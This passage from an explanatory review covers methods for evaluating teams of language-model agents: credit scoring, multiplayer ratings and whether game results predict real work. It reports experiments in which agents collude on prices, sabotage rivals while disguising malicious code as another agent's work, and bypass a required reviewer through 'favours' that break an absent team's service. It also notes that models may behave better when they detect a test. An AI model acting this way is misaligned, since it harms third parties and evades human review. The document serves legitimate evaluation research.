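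In their example with the staff, 12 of the 27 actions helped, so the score is 44%. The same calculation with one member's actions gives that member's score. If the lumberjack took nine actions and six helped, the lumberjack would score 67%.

The yes-or-no judgments are fairly reliable. One human annotator agreed with the judge on 69 of 84 actions (82%) from 11 tasks, and a second judge model agreed with it on 84% of a much larger set. The order of the four tested models was also the same with three different judges. The human check is small, but the evidence for these judgments is better than for the ratings in MultiAgentBench.

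The measure undervalues backups and precautions. Suppose one of two caves contains ore, and nobody knows which. Two agents search one cave each, and one finds the ore. The other agent's search counts as waste, although searching both caves at once was the faster plan. A team that sent one agent to the right cave by luck would get a higher score. The problem would be worse with rival teams, because a guard who scares off every attacker may never take an action that leads to the goal.

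Waiting also lowers the score. Every agent in AgentWorld must act in every round, so a lumberjack who has delivered all the logs keeps adding to the total number of actions until the others finish. Shu and colleagues partly offset such losses by telling the judge to count any action that was even somewhat helpful as useful, so they treat the score as an upper limit on the share of useful actions.

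Failed tasks score zero, even if the team was one stick short of a staff. This explains much of the benchmark's headline result, that less than a third of all actions contributed to success even for the best model:

| Model | Tasks solved | Useful actions in solved tasks | Average over all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52% | 60.9% | 32.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45% | 65.3% | 29.4% |
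| GPT-5 Mini | 36% | 57.1% | 20.6% |

The last column is roughly the product of the other two. When Gemini's teams succeeded, most of their actions were useful, and their average is low mainly because they failed so often. Claude's teams wasted less effort than Gemini's in the tasks they solved, but they rank lower overall because they solved fewer. Claude may not be more efficient, though, because the two models solved different tasks and Claude's may have been easier. Comparing them only on tasks that both solved would be fairer.

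### Credit for each member

The share of useful actions doesn't show how much a member mattered, because it counts every useful action equally. One agent may take twenty useful steps that any teammate could have taken, while another takes a single step that no other agent could have taken.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, measures an agent's importance more directly. *Shapley-Coop* (2025), a paper on language-model agents, describes it as the "average value that agent i brings when joining a team".

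A tester calculates an agent's Shapley value by imagining the agents joining the team one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging what that agent adds when it joins.

Suppose a job is worth 6 points and needs agent 1 together with either agent 2 or agent 3. The agent whose arrival first makes the job possible adds all 6 points:

| Order of joining | Agent 1 adds | Agent 2 adds | Agent 3 adds |
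|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **4** | **1** | **1** |

Agent 1 gets the most credit because no other agent can replace it. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) lists three properties that make such a division fair. Agents that contribute equally get equal credit, an agent that changes nothing gets zero, and the credits add up to the team's result. An agent that lowers the team's result can get negative credit.

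A method that takes less computation is to remove one agent at a time and see how much the result falls. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) uses this as an approximation because calculating exact credit for all agents is intractable in its setting. In the example, removing agent 1 lowers the score by 6 points, but removing agent 2 or agent 3 alone doesn't change it. Agents 2 and 3 would both get zero credit, although the job needs one of them. The method gives too much credit when a job needs two particular agents. Removing either one loses all 6 points, so their credits add up to 12.

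The Shapley value can also mislead about who worked in a particular game, because it reflects what each agent could have contributed. If agent 2 did all the work that agent 1 needed while agent 3 did nothing, agents 2 and 3 would still get 1 point each.

Its main practical drawback is that a tester has to know what every possible group of agents would achieve, and *n* agents can form 2ⁿ − 1 groups.

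| Agents | Groups to test | Games, at 50 per group |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 350 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 51,150 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 52,428,750 |

Evaluators can test fewer groups by sampling some of the joining orders at random, though this only estimates the credits. With 20 agents, 100 random orders require at most 2,000 groups.

Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) point out in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that removing a language-model agent also changes what the others read, so they may respond differently for the rest of the run. The tester has to choose whether to leave the removed agent's seat empty or fill it with a weak reference model. In a game of doubles, these options give different results, so the credits depend on the choice.

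Jiang and colleagues avoid the reruns by calculating credit from a single run. A language model traces each scored part of the final answer back to the agents that supplied or transformed the information. A program then works out which groups of agents were sufficient and divides the credit among them. In a medical question-answering task with three agents, this method used 85.7% fewer model calls than the full calculation, which matches one run instead of seven. The two methods' rankings of the agents agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.81.

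A single run, however, shows only what happened in it. If agents 1 and 2 did the 6-point job while agent 3 stood by, the record doesn't show that agent 3 could have replaced agent 2. The credits would be 3, 3 and 0 instead of 4, 1 and 1, which reflects more accurately who did the work but is less useful for deciding which agent the team could do without. Jiang and colleagues also found that an agent could contribute little to the answer and still do great damage when it malfunctioned.

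### Scoring against rivals

A team's own points don't show whether it beat anyone. BattleAgentBench, for example, counts hits but not wins. The margin of victory takes the rival into account, but its average may not show how often a team won. One of the Werewolf measures subtracts the number of surviving werewolves from the number of surviving villagers. Villagers average −1 on it if they lose every game by one survivor, but also if they win half their games by one and lose the other half by three.

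Judged scores have a different problem, which is that they may not directly measure results. In the bargaining scenario of MultiAgentBench, two sellers negotiate with two buyers. A language model rates their strategies, their progress towards a realistic deal and how constructively they interact, but doesn't directly rate how good a price each side got. A seller who talks a buyer into a terrible deal might even lose points because the outcome is unbalanced. The ratings also barely distinguish the five models, which all scored between 71.7 and 74.5.

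Wins are usually the clearest measure of rivalry, but a win rate depends on the opponents. In the game Undercover, *LLMARENA* tested each model against four copies of GPT-3.5, because the model would have had almost no chance against GPT-4.

### Ratings for games with many players

To adjust for the strength of opponents in games with more than two players, testers often use the Plackett–Luce model. If player *i* has skill *sᵢ*, its chance of winning is

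P(*i* wins) = exp(*sᵢ*) / (exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + … + exp(*sₙ*))

where exp(*s*) is the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *s*. Suppose four players have skills of 1, 0, 0 and 0. Since exp(1) = 2.718 and exp(0) = 1, the strongest player wins 2.718/(2.718 + 3) of the games, or about 48%.

The same player's win rate changes with the field, although its skill stays at 1:

| Opponents' skills | Chance of winning |
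|---|---|
| 0 | 73% |
| 0, 0, 0 | 48% |
| 1, 0, 0 | 37% |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 31% |

A tester works backwards from the results of many games to the skills that best explain them. Only differences in skill matter, because adding 1 to everyone's skill leaves every chance unchanged. With two players, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model, the basis of Elo ratings.

The model can also use the full finishing order. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) compares this to drawing balls from an urn. The formula gives each player's chance of coming first, then the winner is removed and the same formula gives the remaining players' chances of coming second. Full orders give more information per game than wins alone, which matters when each game is expensive.

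In a game between teams, a tester can treat each line-up as one player. Adding up the members' separate ratings would be riskier, because the mixed teams in ALEM did worse on joint tasks than each member's results with copies of itself suggested.

### Agent Island

*Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) used this kind of rating for another game modelled on *Survivor*. Seven agents, each running on a different model, play under anonymous names. In each round, every agent chooses another for a private conversation, makes a speech to the group and votes secretly to eliminate someone. After five rounds, two agents remain, and the five eliminated agents vote for the winner. To win, an agent therefore has to avoid elimination without antagonising the agents that will vote in the final.

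 The paper, published in May 2026, covers 999 games with 49 models. Murphy reports each model's weight, which is the exponentiated skill in the formula, so a reader can put it in directly:

| Model | Weight |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.64 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.10 |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 2.86 |

Against six opponents with a weight of 1, GPT-5.5 would win 5.64/11.64 of its games, or 48%. If GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-codex replaced two of those opponents, its chance of winning would fall to 5.64/15.60, or 36%. It actually won 68 of 152 games, or 45%, compared with 14% for an average player in a seven-player game.

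GPT-5.5's lead is well established within this pool. The 95% interval for its weight runs from 3.7 to 8.0, and its estimated chance of being better than GPT-5.2 is more than 99%. The order of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-codex is much less certain. The ratings count only who won, so an agent that lost the final vote gets no more credit than the one eliminated first. Murphy notes that this makes it slower to tell the models' skills apart.

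### Why a rating depends on the field

The Plackett–Luce model corrects for the strength of opponents, but it assumes that the odds of one player beating another stay the same whoever else is in the game. Alliances break this assumption. Suppose A and B win equally often when C is the third player. If D replaces C and helps A, A will win more often than B. The model gives each player only one weight, so A's weight will depend on how often the tester included D.

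Murphy found evidence of such an effect in the final votes. When the two finalists came from different companies, voters from a finalist's own company were 8.3 percentage points more likely than other voters to support it (95% interval 4.7 to 11.8). The estimate accounts for some companies' finalists being more popular with all voters.

| Finalist's company | Extra support from its own models | p |
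|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15.7 points | below 0.001 |
| Google | 10.4 points | 0.13 |
| xAI | 7.5 points | 0.12 |
| Anthropic | 3.7 points | 0.18 |

Only the OpenAI result is clear on its own. The others are compatible with no preference, but also with a fairly large one.

The cause is uncertain. The agents played under anonymous names, so they may have preferred a familiar style of argument without knowing whose it was. Models from the same company may also have formed more alliances with each other earlier in the game, then voted for their allies in the final vote. Comparing votes by agents that had and had not been allied with the finalist would help separate these explanations.

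A modest preference can noticeably change who wins. Suppose two finalists are equally good and each of five voters is equally likely to choose either. If two of the voters instead each have a 58% chance of choosing the same finalist, that finalist's chance of winning rises from 50% to 56%, and the rating system would count the extra wins as skill.

Murphy acknowledges that this calls the scoring model into question. At least 11 of the 49 models came from OpenAI, so when an OpenAI model was a finalist, the voters often included other OpenAI models. GPT-5.5's lead is probably too large to be explained by this preference alone, but smaller gaps between models from different companies are less reliable. A tester could check them by rating the models again in games with only one model from each company. If the order changed, the original ratings partly reflected which other models were playing.

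## Whether results in games predict behaviour in real work

A rating measures how well a model did in one game against one set of players. Anyone deploying a team of agents needs to know whether models that cooperate well in the game will also cooperate well in real work. They can expect this only if the game and the work require the same behaviour and the model treats them alike.

### The case for games

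In a game, the tester controls the incentives. Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, could set the same decision in 40 different stories without changing its payoffs. Outcomes are also easy to judge, because theory often identifies both the selfish choice and the best choice for the group.

Games are also quick to repeat. In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026), running six games once took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for one scientific project. About 20 runs of the games gave a stable estimate of a model's behaviour.

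Observing agents in an open setting offers none of this control. In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich follows the AI Village, where agents with their own computers pursue a shared goal through chat, email and shared documents. Observers may notice behaviour that no tester would have thought to build into a game, but without a comparison group they cannot establish what caused it.

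### Models that know the game

The best-known games appear many times in models' training text, so a model may repeat a familiar answer without working out what the payoffs reward. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player offers a share of 100 points and the other accepts or rejects it. Normally, both get nothing if the offer is rejected, but people still tend to reject offers below about a third.

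In the altered version, the responder got 40 points for rejecting, so a player who wants the most points should reject anything below 40 and accept anything above it. Only one of twelve open models set its threshold correctly, and it was the only one trained to reason. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37. This matches what people do in the ordinary game, but it loses points in the altered one. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points.

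Recall does not fully explain how models play. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) disguised simple games such as tic-tac-toe. Models often recognised the games under mild disguises and rarely under harder ones, yet most played about as well in both cases. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models presumably trained on the same literature about the prisoner's dilemma played it in very different styles. This is weaker evidence, because the models could also differ in what they recall.

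### Models that react to wording

The names of the moves can affect how models play more than the payoffs do. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), the larger models cooperated at or near 100% of the time when the moves were called Cooperate and Defect, even when the payoffs changed. When the moves were renamed Circle and Square, all four models played a mixture of the two.

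Dong and colleagues measured how wording affects models' choices in seven economic games. They fitted a simple rule that predicts a model's choices from the payoffs under some wordings, and compared it with a rule fitted under a new wording. Their measure is 0 if the two rules relate to the model's choices in the same way and 1 if the rules have nothing in common. It averaged 0.052 for choices between lotteries, 0.464 for public goods games and 0.525 for trust games. Behaviour therefore carried over worst to new wordings in the games that testers use to study cooperation. These averages come from four models that are small or old. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did well in three games, none of which was about sharing or trust.

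When Bin Tareaf presented the same information in a different form, behaviour changed clearly in only 8 of 71 comparisons, but some of these changes were large. Listing the two moves in the opposite order lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points.

A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is in a game. People who bluff at cards can be scrupulous at work, and an agent that deceives its rivals in Cooperate to Compete might not deceive a colleague. A model might instead behave worse in real work than in a game, if it behaves better when it detects signs of a test. To find out, a tester would have to build the game's payoffs into a long work task, with real files and tools, and compare the model's choices in the two settings. Rewording a short game isn't enough, because the new version is still a short game.

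### Six games and a science project

Kumar and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether games predict teamwork. They put 41 open models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, through six economic games with two groups of five players. The same models then worked on a scientific project, in which four teams of two or three agents prepared the data, built a model, evaluated it and wrote the report. The teams shared one budget of between 50 cents and $10. The data were synthetic, so the correct findings were known.

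A language model graded each report from 0 to 100 on its accuracy, the quality of its methods and presentation, and its completeness. The table shows how many points higher or lower the grades were for models that scored one standard deviation higher on a given behaviour.

| Game | Behaviour | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link: the lowest effort limits everyone's payoff | Effort | +1.9 | −3.9 | −9.6 |
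| Collective risk: players must reach a joint target or may lose their savings | Contribution | +0.2 | +1.3 | −2.3 |
| O-Ring: one poor contribution can ruin the team's product | Amount withdrawn from a shared pool | −2.3 | −16.2 | −23.2 |
| Common pool: whatever players leave grows and is shared | Amount taken | −6.5 | +65.1 | +4.3 (unclear) |
| Common pool with fines | Amount taken | +2.0 | −52.0 | +31.1 |
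| Public goods: players can keep tokens or share them | Contribution to own group | −5.2 | +15.1 | −26.8 |

These figures adjust for the other five games, model size, whether the model was a thinking variant, and its scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. They also adjust for the task, budget, team size and prompt.

The table doesn't support a general link between cooperation in games and better work, although Kumar and colleagues conclude that a model's cooperative profile robustly predicts its performance in a team. Models that gave more to their group in the public goods game wrote less accurate and less complete reports. Models that made more effort in the weakest-link game wrote slightly more accurate but less complete reports.

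Only the O-Ring game points the same way for all three grades. Kumar and colleagues interpret low withdrawals as conserving a shared resource, but the rules make this doubtful. Players pay for what they withdraw and use it to improve the team's product. If all ten withdraw *w* units, each team produces

1000 × (1 − *w*/20) × (*w*/10)⁵

and both teams need at least 50 for anyone to earn the reward of 20. Withdrawing 5 units each gives 23, which is too little, and withdrawing 6 gives 54. Six is therefore the best amount for the group. A model that goes from 3 to 6 becomes a better teammate, and one that goes from 6 to 9 becomes a wasteful one, but the analysis treats both changes as the same.

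The two common-pool games have large but opposite effects on quality, which is suspicious because their rules differ only in the fines. Models that take a lot in one game probably take a lot in the other, so the estimates may depend on small differences between the two. If a model scores one standard deviation higher in both, its predicted quality changes by only 65.1 − 52.0 = 13.1 points. In a second analysis, which kept the science results from influencing the estimates of game behaviour, the two effects shrank to +41.8 and −26.1. The O-Ring results changed much less.

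The margins of error are probably too narrow as well. The analysis has 3,473 rows from only 41 models, or about 85 per model, and the published formula has no term for similarities among rows from the same model. If those rows have a remaining correlation of 0.2, the formula for agents in the same game reduces the effective number of rows by a factor of 1 + 84 × 0.2, or about 18, so the margins should be about four times as wide. The weakest-link result for accuracy would then be compatible with no effect, but the O-Ring results for quality and completeness would still be clear.

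All the predictors together, including the ability tests and the tasks, explained 30% of the variation in accuracy, 53% in quality and 29% in completeness. These figures don't show how much the games added.

The shared budget was also rarely scarce. At the study's prices, a run with the median number of input and output tokens cost about 15 cents, less than a third of the smallest budget. Budget size had no clear effect on any grade. There were no rival teams either, so the project tested how well teams pass work along a chain more than how they compete for money.

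Comparing the same model with and without a prompt is another way to test whether game results carry over to real work. In the games, asking agents to consider what the others were thinking moved their play closer to the best result for the group. In the science project, the same prompt raised completeness by 2.3 points but had no clear effect on accuracy or quality, which is a smaller benefit than a tester would have expected from the games alone.

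### Experiments that resemble work

Anthropic's experiments come closer to real jobs, although they don't compare each model's work with its score in a separate game. They are useful here because several of their results could not have come from a two-agent game.

| Experiment | Agents | Result | Could two agents have shown it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting prices | 3 to 8 sellers | Sellers agreed on minimum prices by round 3 | Yes, but not whether an agreement survives with more sellers |
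| Conflicting orders | 3 | Sabotage, often followed by a truce | Sabotage yes, but not blaming a third agent |
| Pooling private facts | 4 | Mythos 5 groups were right about 85% of the time, others 17% to 36% | No, because a lone dissenter needs a majority to face |
| Spotting a liar | 1 listener and 4 scripted sources | Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy as lies increased, while Sonnet models fell to 62% | No, because other sources have to expose the liar |
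| Searching for software flaws | 45 | Independent agents found only 12 of the group's 266 flaws | Sharing the work yes, but not at this scale |
| Building a game | 10 to 80 | Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and got most changes accepted | Sharing files yes, but not the effect of group size |

In the pricing experiment, every seller paid the same wholesale price and had instructions to maximise its own profit. The sellers competed for customers but could all gain by keeping prices high. They began to collude almost at once when they had a private channel, and they still matched each other's prices to the penny without one, by reading a public list.

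Collusion among eight sellers is more surprising than among two. Suppose *n* sellers share a profit of 1 in each round, and a seller who undercuts the rest takes the whole 1 once and earns nothing afterwards. If δ is the chance of another round, colluding is worth (1/*n*)/(1 − δ), so it pays when

δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

For collusion to last, the chance of another round has to be at least 50% with two sellers, 67% with three and 87.5% with eight. Anthropic gives no separate results for each number of sellers, so it isn't clear whether collusion weakened as the group grew.

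The three agents with conflicting orders each had to rewrite the same software in a different language, and they had four hours to settle the conflict. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model. Some agents disguised their malicious code as another agent's work, which can turn the victim against the wrong rival when there are three agents. In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents agreed to compete over whose version ran fastest, and the losers gave up their assignments. One agent looked for a measure that would seem neutral but favour its own language. A game with one opponent might have measured the sabotage, but not a settlement that required all three agents to accept the result.

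The experiments on private facts and lies show why a single score for trust would be misleading. In the first experiment, the facts that all four agents knew favoured the wrong option, and each agent had other facts that only it knew. A single agent given all the facts was right nearly every time. Most groups did worse than the 50% expected from guessing, because agents kept their own facts back or gave in to the apparent consensus. The agents needed to trust a lone dissenter more. In the second experiment, one of the four sources lied at a fixed rate, and the listener needed to trust that source less.

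Many copies of a model can also cause trouble by making similar choices. In DivvyBench, this may lead two copies to reach for the same ball, but in a large group it can bring a shared system to a halt. When 30 agents started a software project together, 18 chose the same name for their branch of the code. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity, and they flooded it with automatic requests. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

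All the models in these experiments were Claude models, so the results may not hold for groups that mix models from different companies.

### Help that goes around a review

Most team games reward agents for helping each other, but at work a helpful agent can do damage. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) gave two agents, Alice and Bob, separate tasks in the same codebase, with no shared reward and no instruction to help each other. Alice needs a change to a file that belongs to Bob. She is supposed to ask a reviewer, who approves only changes that don't harm other teams. When the reviewer is unavailable, Bob can still make the change for her because he has permission to edit his own file, which the paper calls a favour.

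Their main test, FavorBench, uses small artificial code projects. Half of the scored tasks are traps, in which the obvious change would break an absent team's service, although a safe alternative always exists. The researchers also adapted *CooperBench*, which uses real software projects but has no absent team to harm. Each model played both Alice and Bob. The FavorBench figures here come from runs that began with two harmless tasks while the reviewer was available.

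| Model | FavorBench: tasks with a favour | FavorBench: trap favours that did harm | Real projects: tasks with a favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 70.2% | 49.7% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.4% | 70.3% | 46.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 43.2% | 75.2% | 87.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 29.0% | 0.0% | 89.0% |

Across all FavorBench runs, 43.7% of the favours on trap tasks harmed the absent team. A score that covered only Alice and Bob would miss this harm, because Alice's task succeeds whether the change is harmful or safe. FavorBench has only two active agents, so a two-agent test can detect such harm if it also measures the effects on others.

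The table also shows that a small test can be a poor guide to the results of a more realistic one. Claude did the fewest favours in the artificial projects and the most in the real ones, while GPT and DeepSeek fell from the two highest counts to the two lowest. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, and the tests differed in other ways, such as Bob being able to approve a change that Alice had already written in the real projects. But anyone who chose Claude because it rarely bypassed the reviewer in FavorBench would have been wrong about how it behaved in the real projects.

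Choudhury and colleagues then tried several remedies with GPT-6 Luna:

- Telling agents to send requests only to the reviewer lowered favours from 86% to 61% of tasks. Bob could still see the requests in the shared channel and acted on them without being asked.
- Telling agents to edit only what their own task needed ended favours completely. Bob still finished his tasks, but Alice could not finish hers.
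- On trap tasks, automatic reports of which change had broken a service lowered the share of harmful favours from 43.9% to 20.7%, while the number of favours rose.

In a separate comparison, the favours also stopped when the reviewer stayed available, and Alice's success rate rose from 54% to 93%. How often the agents went around the review therefore depended heavily on whether the proper route worked.

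### Checks before relying on a game result

Before expecting a result from a game to hold in a deployment, a reader should check several things:

- Whether the deployed agents use the same model and harness. In the group orders of *Worse Together*, blocking payment until an agent had read its messages helped more than adding a lead.
- Whether the agents stand in the same relation to each other. Teammates with a shared reward are poor evidence about agents that serve different users.
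- Whether the result survives neutral names for the moves, a different order of options, and payoffs that make the familiar answer wrong.
- Whether the testers used situations that the developers had not seen. Several entrants in the Concordia contest reported much lower scores on the held-out scenarios.
- Whether the agents will meet copies of themselves or other models.
- Whether they will have similar amounts of time. In FavorBench, GPT did favours in 86% of tasks when Bob had 15 turns, in 43% when he had 8, and in none when he had 4.
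- Whether the score includes harm to people and agents outside the team.

If a mistake would have serious consequences, the best check is a trial on the actual work. The tester can run several models in both the game and the trial and compare the two rankings. This needs more than a few models, because two unrelated rankings match exactly one time in six with three models, but only one time in 120 with five.
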